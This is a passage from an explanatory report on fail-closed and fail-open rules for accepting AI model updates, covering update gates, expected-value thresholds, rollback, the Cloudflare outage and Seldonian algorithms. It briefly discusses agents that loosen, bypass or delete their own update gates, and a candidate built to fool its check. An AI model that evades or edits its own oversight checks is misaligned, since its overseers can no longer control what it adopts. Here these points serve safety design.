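# Fail-closed and fail-open rules for accepting learning updates in AI systems

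## What a learning update is, and what it means to fail open or closed

Many AI systems keep changing after people start using them. Developers retrain a model on fresh data, rewrite the instructions that steer it, or let it keep notes from earlier work and consult them later. A *learning update* is any such lasting change to what a system has learned. For each update, a person or a program has to decide whether the changed version should replace the one in use. A *fail-closed* rule keeps the old version unless the change passes explicit checks. A *fail-open* rule adopts the change unless a check rejects it. The two rules lead to different decisions only when a check is missing, breaks down or gives no clear answer.

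Suppose a mail provider retrains its spam filter every night on the messages that users marked as junk or rescued from the junk folder that day. The filter in service at midnight is the *incumbent*. The training run is the *proposer*, the term for whatever generates changes, which in other systems may be a user, a remote device or the system itself. It produces a second filter, the *candidate*. A program called the *gate* then tests the candidate on, say, 10,000 messages that people have sorted by hand, and uses the result to choose which filter handles the morning's mail. The conditions a candidate must meet are the gate's *admissibility rule*. The rule might require the candidate to catch at least as much spam as the incumbent without sending more genuine mail to junk. The chosen filter becomes the incumbent for the following night, when the process repeats.

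### Where a change can land

Retraining changes the filter's weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The provider can also keep the weights fixed and change the *harness*, meaning the prompts, rules, tools and control code around the model. A new rule that mail from the payroll office never goes to junk is a harness change, and it can do as much good or damage as retraining. Some systems also write to a stored memory. An assistant that reads mail might save a note that invoices from a certain sender are genuine, and act on it for months. In federated learning, many phones each train a copy of the model on their owner's mail and send only the resulting weight changes to a server that averages them. The candidate then combines changes from thousands of proposers, few of which the provider can inspect.

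The same fault can often call for a change in any of several places, depending on its cause. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn from their own practice, gives the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. If the arm's controller lacks the right movement, an expert's correction can teach it. If the arm mistakes a light touch for a firm hold, engineers can refit the model it uses to predict contact. If it once recovered from this failure but kept no record, a saved recovery program will help next time. If the problem is in how the robot learns, the remedy is to rewrite the code that scores its attempts. This last change leaves the robot in service exactly as it was but alters the proposer, which affects every later candidate. Whoever builds a gate has to decide whether changes of that kind must also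 go through it.

### Locks, valves and default permissions

The terms "fail open" and "fail closed" come from hardware that needs power to work, such as an electric lock, which ends up either unlocked or locked when the power goes out. iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022) explain that a "fail safe" lock unlocks in a power cut because it needs power to stay locked, while a "fail secure" lock stays locked because it needs power to unlock. Fail secure locks are much more common where the lock controls entry from outside, since a fail safe lock would let anyone walk in during a blackout. Building codes typically require fail safe operation for hardware that could trap people inside, such as electromagnetic locks, and for the doors people use to escape from a stairwell during a fire. Most locks of either kind always let people out, so the label describes passage in only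 one direction. The right setting depends on whether it would be worse to let an intruder in or to trap someone inside.

Control valves in pipework work the same way, with compressed air pushing in one direction and a spring pushing in the other. If the air supply fails, the spring moves the valve. *Valve Actuators*, a training text, calls the valve "fail-open" if the spring then opens it and "fail-closed" if the spring shuts it. Control Global, a publication on process control, lists two more possibilities, in which the valve stays in its last position or keeps regulating the flow.

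An update gate that fails closed is most like the valve that stays where it was. It blocks changes to the system, which keeps running as before. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) notes that setting the update to zero prevents further change in the model but does not by itself keep a robot or a vehicle safe. That takes a separate fallback behaviour, with its own verification. Similarly, if the mail provider's filter was already losing invoices last night, it will keep losing them after the gate refuses tonight's candidate.

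The label "fail-open" on a valve describes only what happens when it loses air or power. *Can a Fail-Open Valve Fail Closed?*, a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes a fail-open chilled-water valve that stayed shut because a mechanical linkage had broken, although the air supply had not failed. The valve was signalling "open" while it was closed. A claim that an update gate is fail-closed likewise needs to specify which failures it covers. A gate may keep the incumbent when its test program crashes, but still accept a candidate when the program reads an empty test file and reports no errors.

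Computer security has a similar idea. In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight design principles, including "fail-safe defaults", which bases access on permission rather than exclusion. A user can open a file only if some stated condition grants access, so a case nobody thought about ends in refusal, an error that is soon noticed. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. Because a "fail safe" lock opens while a "fail-safe" default refuses access, "failing open" and "failing closed" are clearer terms. Applied to learning, the principle treats the candidate as the outsider and protects the incumbent's place. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) uses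 "fail-closed" differently, to describe redundant refusal mechanisms inside a model that keep working when a hostile prompt suppresses one of them.

### The two rules

Write $M_t$ for the incumbent in round $t$, $C_t$ for the candidate, and $V_t$ for whatever the check returns. The fail-closed rule is

$$M_{t+1} = \begin{cases} C_t & \text{if } V_t = \text{pass} \\ M_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

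and the fail-open rule is

$$M_{t+1} = \begin{cases} M_t & \text{if } V_t = \text{fail} \\ C_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Everything that separates them sits in the word "otherwise".

| What the check returns | Next version, fail-closed | Next version, fail-open |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Candidate | Candidate |
| Fail | Incumbent | Incumbent |
| Nothing (missing, crashed or timed out) | Incumbent | Candidate |
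| An inconclusive result | Incumbent | Candidate |

A programmer can easily write one rule while intending the other. "If the check passed, adopt" is fail-closed, and "if the check did not fail, adopt" is fail-open. The two rules do the same thing when the check returns pass or fail, so a trial under normal conditions will not show the difference. They differ when the check returns neither, as on a night when the hand-sorted messages fail to load.

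Published algorithms refuse a change by default. In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026), a party looks for a private exception to a rule that it shares with others. The algorithm finds the exception that best fits the party's records and counts how many errors it removes. It returns the exception only if that number reaches a set minimum and a simulation shows that chance would seldom produce so large an improvement. Otherwise, it returns the empty edit, which leaves the shared rule unchanged. If the best exception removes no errors, the algorithm skips the simulation and uses the value least favourable to the change in place of its result.

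Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Residual Closure*, derive a guarantee from the same rule. Their gate commits a candidate only if it passes an audit and is at least as good as the incumbent would be, without further learning, under the next round's conditions. If the gate refuses the candidate, the incumbent carries over. Either way, the next version is never worse than the carried-over incumbent. The proof is short because it relies entirely on the audit, and Li and colleagues say plainly that their theorem provides neither an audit nor a candidate that improves on anything. The guarantee also covers only the harm that updating could do. For example, a spam filter that nobody updates still gets worse as spammers change their wording, and the guarantee does not cover that loss.

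The case in the last row of the table is often the ordinary one. In *When Validation Stops Learning*, Ma and Wu (2026) give their gate three verdicts. Accept means that the evidence puts the candidate above the required level on every task, reject means that it puts the candidate below that level on at least one, and *defer* means that the evidence is insufficient either way. The gate also defers when evidence is missing or a required test would exceed the budget. Ma and Wu ran three statistical gates on the same stream of 256 updates to a simulated robot that pushes objects. With a budget of 200 trial runs per update, all three gates deferred every time, so the robot learned nothing under the fail-closed rule. A fail-open rule would have adopted all 256 updates on the same verdicts.

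How much harm a fail-open gate does when its check never reaches a verdict depends on the proposer. Such a gate is the same as no gate, and Ma and Wu also simulated robots that adopted every update. One trained only on each new task as it arrived and finished with a success rate of 28.1%, worse than the 31.4% of a robot that never updated. Another mixed stored demonstrations of old tasks into its training and reached 100%. The simulator was deliberately simple, with one action per attempt, so the size of these numbers means little for real robots. Still, the results show that adopting updates by default can be harmful or harmless with the same gate, so nobody can predict which by looking at the gate alone.

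### Default, strictness and enforcement

People who call a gate "fail-closed" often mean more than the formula contains. The formula fixes what happens without a clear verdict, but not how much a candidate has to show to pass. A *greedy gate* accepts any candidate whose measured score is higher than the incumbent's. It is fail-closed in the exact sense because it keeps the incumbent if the test yields no score. Yet at the mail provider, a new filter would pass by sorting just one more message correctly out of 10,000. If the two filters are equally good, the candidate will score higher by luck a little under half the time. A fail-open gate can also have a strict standard, as when a provider puts each candidate through fifty demanding tests but adopts it anyway on nights when the test server is down.

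Gates with the same default can admit updates at different rates. At a budget of 2,000 trial runs, one of Ma and Wu's gates admitted 81 of the 256 updates and another admitted none. Both gates deferred when the evidence was insufficient, and both required the same performance from the candidate. They differed only in the statistical method used to reach a verdict from the trial runs.

A standard can also weaken without any change to the default, if someone quietly drops a condition that a candidate update keeps failing. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* guards against this by treating every relaxation as a new specification that needs its own certificate. The controller may drop a demand for faster progress if its operators authorised this beforehand, but it may not silently remove a condition that protects against risk.

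Enforcement is a separate property of a gate, and concerns whether a change can reach service without going through it. The mail provider may test each night's weights carefully but let any support engineer add senders to the trusted list by hand. Its gate is then fail-closed, and perhaps strict, but covers only part of what the filter learns. Enforcement is harder when the system proposes changes to itself. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a gate the agent can loosen, bypass or delete becomes one more thing for the agent to optimise and is not a safety mechanism. The remedies it considers include monitors that the agent cannot alter, approval by an outside system and limits built into hardware, and it acknowledges that each has weaknesses.

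*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes one attempt to build such a barrier, in a software platform for AI agents called Antahkarana. The part of the platform that proposes improvements can write only policy rules, so it cannot edit the tests used to evaluate it. Developers write those tests before the feature they apply to. A proposal that makes the policy stricter takes effect automatically, while one that makes it looser waits until a human merges it. The platform closes any proposal submitted without a prediction of its effects. Soni, the sole author, reports his own results. He exhaustively checked that no action gets around the platform's control layer, but only in a simplified model with 291 states. The running code is linked to that model only by replaying recorded activity through the model.

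## The argument for refusing updates by default, premise by premise

When a check gives no clear verdict, the published gates described so far keep the incumbent. The argument for that default has three premises:

1. The incumbent is acceptable, and the people who run it know this.
2. Adopting a bad update costs more than missing a good one.
3. People notice and correct a wrongful refusal, but a wrongful acceptance goes unnoticed.

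If all three premises are true, a refusal leaves the system in a state acceptable to its users, risks only the smaller loss, and does not last long if it was a mistake. The argument comes from computer security, where a typical request is to open a file, and it is harder to defend when the request is to change what a system has learned.

### An incumbent that ages or has a known fault

In access control, a refusal does not make matters worse, because a user who is denied more access can still use the information she had before. Massacci gives this explanation in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, but adds that it assumes a system whose purpose is to provide information. Where software controls machines, leaving things as they are can be dangerous. One of his examples is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots tried to override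 anti-stall software that was acting on faulty sensor readings. By his account, the software denied them control and put the aircraft into a dive.

An update gate relies on a similar assumption about its incumbent, and that assumption can fail because the world changes while the incumbent stays the same. Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries and screens traffic for websites, uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. It refreshes the file listing the traits the model uses every few minutes, because attackers change their tactics quickly. A version that was acceptable in the morning may be letting bots through by the evening, even though its test results still look good, because those results only describe the traffic at the time of the test.

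The incumbent may also have a fault that the update would repair. Suppose the mail provider's filter is sending payroll messages to junk and tonight's candidate should fix this, but the test program crashes. Keeping the incumbent then means accepting a definite harm to avoid a possible one. That may still be the right decision, but the provider can no longer defend it by saying that the incumbent works.

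Even so, a flawed current system does not justify accepting every proposed update. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) reports experiments on a credit-screening pipeline built from AI agents. The pipeline started out degraded, and proposers suggested changes to its harness. With a gate, the pipeline recovered in all three sets of conditions. Without the gate, in one of those sets, it made 940 excess errors during the repair period, compared with 780 for a pipeline that nobody tried to repair.

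A provider can check whether its current version has become outdated by rerunning the gate's tests on it with new material. If both the update and the current version fail, the choice between them depends on how likely each is to cause problems and how serious those problems would be.

### What each mistake costs

With a perfect check, nobody would have to decide which mistake is worse. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program can check perfectly if the candidates are programs that can depend on its decision. The proof constructs a candidate that works out what the check will decide about it and is built to fail at its task if accepted and succeed if refused, so the check is wrong either way. A retrained spam filter doesn't behave this way, but a test on 10,000 messages is only a sample, so the mail provider will sometimes be wrong too and has to decide which error to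 risk.

Suppose that adopting a good update brings a gain $G$ compared with keeping the incumbent, and adopting a bad one brings a loss $L$. If the candidate is good with probability $p$, adopting it changes the expected outcome by

$$pG - (1-p)L.$$

Keeping the incumbent changes nothing. Adopting is therefore the better choice when this amount is above zero, which happens when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

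If $L = 99$ and $G = 1$, the candidate needs a more than 99% chance of being good. A candidate with a 90% chance has an expected result of $0.9 - 9.9 = -9$. If $L = G$, the threshold drops to 50%, and the same candidate has an expected gain of $0.8G$.

The premise that a false acceptance does more harm than a false refusal is thus not enough to justify refusal. It means a candidate should be accepted only if its chance of being good exceeds some threshold above one half, but the candidate may meet that threshold. Suppose the provider's nightly retraining has improved the filter on 95 nights out of 100. If a bad filter does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, the threshold is about 91%, and adopting the result without a check makes sense. If it does 99 times as much harm, the threshold rises to 99%, and adopting the result unchecked no longer makes sense.

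The default applies only when the check has returned no verdict, so $p$ should be the chance that the candidate is good *given* that the check returned no verdict. If the test server lost power, the failure has nothing to do with the candidate, and the proposer's usual record is a fair guide to $p$. If the candidate crashed the test program, $p$ is probably lower. An attacker may also have caused the failure, either to get a bad update in or to keep a good one out.

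Some proposers have much better records than others. In Ma and Wu's tests, a simulated robot that rehearsed old tasks and adopted every update did better than any of the gated robots. Luo and colleagues report the opposite result for an AI agent that repeatedly revised a robot agent's harness. Accepting every revision made the robot agent worse within a few rounds, while accepting only revisions that beat the current version raised success on simulated tasks from 51% to 67%.

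Accepting without a check can be rational even when a check is available, because checks cost money and turn away some good updates. Say a check passes good candidates with probability $s$ and bad ones with probability $f$, and costs $c$ to run. It does better than adopting everything when

$$(1-p)(1-f)L > p(1-s)G + c.$$

The left side is the harm that the check prevents, and the right side is the improvement it blocks plus its running cost.

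*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a gate for blocking false improvements in model updates. In one part of its evaluation, a naive rule accepted 3,562 updates, of which 445 (12.5%) were false improvements. The BRIDGE gate accepted 1,217, of which 7 were false. The next table converts these counts into net value, assuming for simplicity that each real improvement is worth 1 and all false ones are equally harmful. It leaves out the resources needed to run either rule.

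| Cost of each false improvement | Naive rule | BRIDGE gate | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,672 | 1,203 | 0 |
| 5 | 892 | 1,175 | 0 |
| 10 | −1,333 | 1,140 | 0 |
| 99 | −40,938 | 517 | 0 |

The naive rule does best until the harm from accepting a false improvement is about 4.4 times the benefit of a real one. Beyond about 7 times, it does worse than refusing everything. The gate does better than refusing everything until the ratio reaches about 173. These figures probably make the naive rule look better than it is, since an update that brings no real improvement may be harmless at low ratios but seriously harmful at high ones, and nobody measured the harm. Still, they show that the choice of rule can depend heavily on a ratio few providers have estimated.

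Both $G$ and $L$ also depend on the state of the incumbent. As a spam filter ages, a good replacement becomes more valuable and a bad one does less damage. Even if $L$ stays at 99, the threshold falls from 99% to 75% when the gain from a good update grows from 1 to 33. A default that a provider set when the incumbent was new may therefore no longer suit it a year later.

### Which mistakes come to light

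Saltzer and Schroeder argued for refusal partly because of how a badly built mechanism fails. In a passage Massacci reprints, they write that a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to fail by refusing access, "a safe situation, since it will be quickly detected", while one that lists what to exclude tends to fail by allowing access, "a failure which may go unnoticed in normal use".

An employee who is wrongly denied access to a file she needs will call the help desk, but an intruder who is wrongly given access will not. With learning updates, usually nobody notices a wrongful refusal. If the mail provider's gate wrongly refuses a filter that would have caught 5% more spam, users see as much spam as before and have no reason to suspect they could have seen less. The exception is a repair that someone asked for. A customer who reported missing payroll messages will complain again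 if they are still missing next week.

Computer scientists call a problem with this kind of one-sided feedback "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes the example behind the name, in which a learner in a packing plant judges apples by their appearance and discovers whether one is bad only by tasting it. In the formal version that *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) uses, the learner sees the true answer only after predicting "1". Similarly, when a gate refuses a candidate, the candidate never handles any mail, so the provider never learns how it would have done.

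This lack of feedback can keep a gate too cautious indefinitely. Suppose that 95% of the provider's candidate updates are good, but the provider believes the figure is 50% and that a bad update does ten times as much harm as a good one does good. The gate will refuse every unclear case, so the provider never gets the evidence that would correct its belief. The gate's record will still look spotless because, as Ma and Wu point out, a gate that accepts nothing can have no harmful admissions while the learner makes no progress.

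The provider can obtain the missing evidence by running refused candidates on a copy of each day's mail without letting them sort the real mail. Ma and Wu did something similar in their simulator, testing every candidate, adopted or not, on 4,096 separate starting conditions for each task. This let them count the good updates that each gate had missed. The audit took more testing than they allowed the gates for making decisions, even at the highest limit.

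As the premise claims, wrongful acceptances often go unnoticed in learning. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* gives the example of an industrial fault detector whose average error improves while it loses the ability to detect a rare but serious fault. A gate based only on the average would accept the change. *SAGE* (2026), a study of agents that rewrite their own skills, found that gates based on a total score accepted edits that caused such regressions, and that the regressions lasted. Its own gate compares the old and new versions item by item and accepts an edit only when the gains reliably outweigh the losses. In one mathematics test, the regression rate fell from 36.5% to 0% and the final score rose from 34.15 to 48.78. Refusing more edits did not lower the agents' performance, because many of the edits that the ordinary gate accepted were undoing earlier gains.

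The credit-screening experiments show how one-sided complaints can make a system worse. The pipeline received feedback on most of its false alarms but on few of the cases it had wrongly let through. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* reports that, without a gate, 309 adopted changes increased the true error. In one set of conditions, the pipeline ended up missing an average of 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged, while its false-alarm rate matched that of an ideal repair. Anyone watching only the false alarms would have concluded that the repair had worked. With the gate, the same proposers got 144 changes adopted across 90 runs, and none increased the true error.

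Under another set of conditions, loosening the screen happened to be the right fix, and the ungated pipeline's missed cases stayed close to the ideal. Visible failures are therefore a usable guide when fixing them requires the same change as fixing the hidden ones. Operators of a live system seldom know whether it does, because they can't see the hidden failures.

### How much rollback is worth

Restoring the previous version limits the damage from a bad update. Write the loss as

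$$L = hT + D,$$

where $h$ is the harm per day while the bad version is in service, $T$ is the number of days until someone replaces it, and $D$ is the damage that remains afterwards. A filter that does 33 units of harm a day for three days costs 99 units. With $G = 1$ and no lasting damage, it takes a 99% chance of success to justify adopting such an update. If the provider restores the old filter within an hour, the loss falls to about 1.4 and the threshold to 58%.

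Releasing the update to a few users first has a similar effect. If 1% of customers get the new filter for those three days, and harm is proportional to the number of people exposed, the loss is about 1 and the threshold is about 50%. The provider can also check the update by comparing those customers' complaints with everyone else's.

Both calculations assume that someone notices the problem. $T$ starts at adoption, so a ten-second rollback helps little if the provider takes a month to discover the fault. The silent errors described above are the ones that make $T$ long. Easy rollback therefore supports a more permissive default mainly for updates whose failures are obvious.

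Rollback does not reduce $D$, the permanent damage. If the same bad filter also causes 10 units of permanent damage, say because users' invoices went unpaid, the threshold is still 92% even when the old version is restored within an hour. Luo and colleagues make the same point about robots, noting that rollback restores only the computational state and cannot repair a crushed object or a damaged gripper. They conclude that limits on trials and a way to stop them have to be in place before a robot adopts an update.

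The old version may also no longer work. A robot's previous grasping program, for example, may be incompatible with a revised model or memory format, so Luo and colleagues recommend restoring compatible components as a set. Even a complete restoration brings back a system built for earlier conditions. Ma and Wu warn that if the environment has since changed, neither the restored version nor the one it replaces is sure to be suitable.

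### Refusing an update while the service keeps running

A gate can refuse a file without interrupting the service that uses it. Cloudflare's network did not separate the two on 18 November 2025, when a faulty update to its bot detection stopped websites around the world from loading.

According to Cloudflare's post-mortem, the outage began with a change to database permissions. The query that built the bot model's feature file started returning duplicate rows, which more than doubled the size of its output. The bot-detection module normally used about 60 features and had a fixed limit of 200, because it reserved memory in advance. When the new file exceeded that limit, the module raised an error that the surrounding software did not handle. The software that routed customers' traffic crashed, and visitors saw error pages.

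In this report's terms, the feature file was a harness update. The 200-feature limit worked as a check and correctly flagged the candidate as unusable. But a fail-closed rule also requires an instruction to keep the incumbent, and the software had none. The last good file was a few minutes old and would have worked almost as well as a valid new one.

Some customers were still using an older version of Cloudflare's routing software, which gave every request a bot score of zero instead of crashing as the newer version did. Customers who had set rules to block bots would have turned away large numbers of genuine visitors. Neither version refused the faulty file.

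Engineers repaired the fault with a rollback. They stopped the system from producing new files, replaced the bad file with a known good one and restarted the routing software. An automated test had detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors reached customers, but the good file did not go out worldwide until 14:30. The system rebuilt the file every five minutes and at first only sometimes produced a bad one, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published that December, adds that the company's own security controls kept staff from the tools they needed. In the formula for the loss, $T$ was about three hours, even though the failure was obvious.

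According to the plan, the module that read the file should have fallen back on validated default settings. If the module failed anyway, the routing software should have let traffic through with a passable classification. The plan also cites the speed of the change as a cause. Cloudflare released new software in stages, starting with its own employees, but sent configuration changes to the whole network within seconds. Another such change caused a shorter outage on 5 December, when engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability.

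Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, reports that the work is finished. The company's systems now refuse a configuration they cannot read and continue with the old one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no old configuration is available, the bot-detection system fails open and lets traffic through. For other products, engineers choose between failing open and failing closed according to whether reduced service is better than none. Most configuration changes now go out in stages and are rolled back automatically if the network's health deteriorates. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic.

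The bot-detection system has separate defaults for updates and traffic. It rejects an update file it can't read, but it lets visitors through when it has no usable file. A bank might reasonably keep the same rule for updates but block visitors in that case, since an unscreened login could do more harm than an hour offline.

A service can also stop because it loses something it doesn't need. Massacci describes an attack that cut off the internet connection of a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland. The heaters could have kept working without it, but their software rebooted each time the connection failed, trying to restore it, and eventually shut the heating down. Residents had a freezing week before someone manually reconnected the system behind a firewall.

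Keeping a robot or vehicle running may itself be dangerous, so it needs a fallback behaviour as well as an update gate. Luo and colleagues describe the Neural Simplex Architecture, which hands control to a simpler baseline controller when the learned one issues a potentially unsafe command. The system retrains the learned controller while the baseline is in charge, then gives control back. Its developers tried it in case studies of a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. Learning continues during the emergency, and the machine's safety depends on the baseline controller.

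## What an admissibility rule has to specify

The effect of a fail-closed rule depends heavily on what counts as a clear pass. The mail provider could accept a new spam filter if it beats the old one on a hundred messages, or only if tests on a million messages show that it does no worse on any kind of mail. The first standard would let in many bad filters, and the second might reject every filter. An admissibility rule sets the standard by fixing six things before anyone sees the results. The mail provider might write the following for each.

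| What the rule fixes | The mail provider's choice |
|---|---|
| Claim to test | The candidate catches at least 1 percentage point more spam than the reference |
| Reference version | The filter in service tonight |
| Protected tasks | Delivering payroll messages, invoices and mail from new senders |
| Margin | At most 0.5 points more of each kind goes to junk |
| Evidence | 10,000 hand-sorted messages kept out of training, used for one test |
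| Verdict if evidence is missing | Defer, and keep tonight's filter |

The order matters because a provider that chose its claim afterwards could nearly always find some kind of mail on which the candidate had improved.

### Choices that change the verdict

Listing the protected tasks separately prevents a large gain in one place from hiding a loss in another. *VERDI* (Wu, Nie et al., 2026) describes a system that searches for improvements to world models, which are programs that predict how a scene will change. Before each search, Wu and colleagues fix the goal, the permitted data, the test procedure, the budget, the smallest worthwhile gain and the tolerance on each protected outcome. One change raised the score for smooth motion in a model's videos from 68.75 to 81.53 but worsened a protected measure on a drawer-opening task, so they did not count it as a verified gain.

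The version a candidate is compared with can matter just as much. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, retrain a robot's controller on records of its own near-misses. Their gate compares each candidate with the original controller, not the one now in use, and sets fixed limits on how much the candidate's error on held-out data may grow and how far its first action may move from the original's. A candidate could therefore pass while being worse than the controller it replaces. The gate also doesn't test task success, although average success across ten simulated tasks rose from 66.0% to 74.5% for one of the two robot models. If a gate compares candidates with the controller in use, small permitted losses can accumulate from one update to the next. Ma and Wu instead compare old skills with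 stored versions, and replace a stored version only when the test shows that the new one is at least as good.

A rule also has to specify where its evidence comes from, because a larger sample from an inaccurate source doesn't correct the source's errors. Ma and Wu let a learned model of the robot's surroundings rank candidates, but they never count its predictions as test results. In a separate experiment, they searched for the best pushing action with a model that assumed a straight-line relation between action and distance, when the true relation was curved. After 256 tries, the model's predicted success rate for the chosen action was 40.8 points too high. When they drew new test cases from the model for every try, the gap was still 41.9 points. Both gaps were below half a point when the true relation was a straight line, so the error came from the model's wrong assumption.

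*BRIDGE* uses one pool of data for its gate's decisions and a separate, locked reference set to estimate how often those decisions were wrong. If the provider used the same messages for both, accepting a filter that passed by luck would look like a correct decision.

An admissibility rule needs a separate result for missing evidence, even though a fail-closed gate treats it like any other unclear result. *Beyond Update Counts* (2026), a proposal for evaluating models that update themselves while in use, distinguishes "inconclusive" from "undefined", which means a required record is absent or invalid. When a candidate must meet several conditions, a failure on any of them outranks an undefined result, which outranks an inconclusive one. A lost file therefore can't produce a pass or hide a failure. The provider would keep its old filter in either unclear case, but it would repair the test after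 an undefined result and collect more messages after an inconclusive one.

### Accept, reject or defer

Suppose the new filter catches 2 points more spam than the old one on the test messages. Its advantage on future mail could be larger or smaller. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$, calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated tests, such as 95%. If the rule requires a difference of at least $q$, the verdict is

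$$\begin{cases} \text{accept} & \text{if } L \geq q \\ \text{reject} & \text{if } U < q \\ \text{defer} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With a required gain of 1 point, the same rule can treat two filters with the same measured gain differently:

| Measured gain | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.2 to 2.8 | Accept |
| 2 points | −1 to 5 | Defer |
| 0.5 points | 0.2 to 0.8 | Reject |

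The deferred filter was tested on a smaller sample, so its interval is wider. The rejected filter is almost certainly better than the incumbent, but the provider thinks the improvement is too small to justify a change. A greedy gate, which is based only on the measured score, would have adopted all three.

For a protected task, $q$ is the negative of the margin. If the provider tolerates a loss of 0.5 points on invoices, the lower bound for invoices must be at least −0.5. With several comparisons, Ma and Wu accept an update only if every lower bound reaches its threshold, and reject it if any upper bound falls below its threshold. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires slightly less. An update needs a sufficient gain on at least one target task and an acceptable lower bound on every protected task.

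That proposal also allows for an unreliable evaluator. Its lower bound is the average measured difference minus one allowance for the sample size and another for the evaluator's possible bias. An engineer can compare the two allowances to decide what to do about a deferred update. More trials will help if the sample allowance is larger, but they can't reduce the bias allowance, so if that is larger, the engineer needs a better evaluator.

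### Algorithms that may return "No Solution Found"

Gates of this kind come directly from earlier work in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error a policy, or way of choosing actions. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that is meant to improve a policy without trying bad ones on real customers or patients. The algorithm uses records of an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform, giving more weight to records in which the old policy acted as the new one would.

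The user sets a minimum level of performance and a maximum probability of returning a policy below it. The algorithm uses a fifth of the records to choose one candidate policy, then tests it on the other four-fifths. If the lower bound on the candidate's performance reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". It tests only one candidate because each extra test on the same data adds another chance of accepting a policy below the minimum. If two candidates each have a 5% risk of passing wrongly, the total risk can reach 10%. The risks also add up when the algorithm runs repeatedly. Thomas (2017) corrected the original paper on this point in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*.

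The amount of evidence the algorithm needs depends heavily on how it calculates the bound. In one test problem, Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A bound that assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution could support an improvement with 900 recorded attempts. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, did so with as few as 50. The bootstrap is approximate and can exceed the permitted error rate, but in the Mountain Car runs every method wrongly passed a policy less than 0.6% of the time, against a permitted 5%.

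*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the approach to self-driving cars. Its rule adopts a candidate policy when the lower bound on the candidate's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance, and otherwise keeps the current policy. The rule accounts for chance error in measuring the candidate but not in measuring the current policy, for which it uses a single estimate. If that estimate is too low by chance, a slightly worse candidate could pass. Calculating one interval for the difference in performance between the two policies avoids this problem.

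In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the method from poor performance to any behaviour that a user can define and measure. They called such algorithms "Seldonian", after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure $g$, for which values above zero are unacceptable, and a maximum probability $\delta$. The algorithm $a$, given data $D$, must then satisfy

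$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \leq 0\big) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

When $\delta$ is 5%, the guarantee means that if someone repeated the whole process with many fresh data sets, at most 5% of the runs would end in an unacceptable version. The probability concerns the data, since a particular version either is acceptable or isn't. The guarantee doesn't mean that 95% of accepted updates are good. Suppose a proposer produces only bad candidates and the test wrongly passes 5% of them. Every accepted update is then bad, although the guarantee has held.

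Thomas and colleagues tested the method on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exams. Three standard learning methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the work, puts the gap at about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian versions kept the gap within the required 0.05 and never returned "No Solution Found". In another experiment, the algorithm adjusted insulin doses for a simulated diabetic patient, on the condition that low blood sugar did not become more common. It met that condition in all 200 trials and found improvements using between one and five months of data. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its scoring penalised it.

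"No Solution Found" is a usable answer when a tolerable system is already in place. The supplement to the 2019 paper acknowledges that some problems require a program to make a decision with nothing to fall back on, so the method may not suit them. It also notes that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" trivially satisfies the definition. Requiring certainty would have much the same effect, which is why, according to UMass Amherst, users can choose a probability.

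### Proving that an old skill has not changed

Ma and Wu show how a valid rule can come close to that trivial case by accident. Suppose a robot knows two tasks and has just trained on a third. The gate makes three comparisons, one to confirm that the new skill has improved and two to confirm that neither old skill has declined by more than 5 points. In each paired trial, the candidate and a reference version attempt the task from the same starting position. The result is +1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the reference does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail.

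Suppose the update leaves one old skill unchanged, so every trial gives 0. The gate still needs enough zeros to rule out a loss of more than 5 points. The total permitted error is 5%, and the first update may use about 3.04% because Ma and Wu reserve the rest for later updates.

A common way to calculate the interval is Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a distance $r$ from the average to either bound:

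$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2m/\alpha)}{n}}.$$

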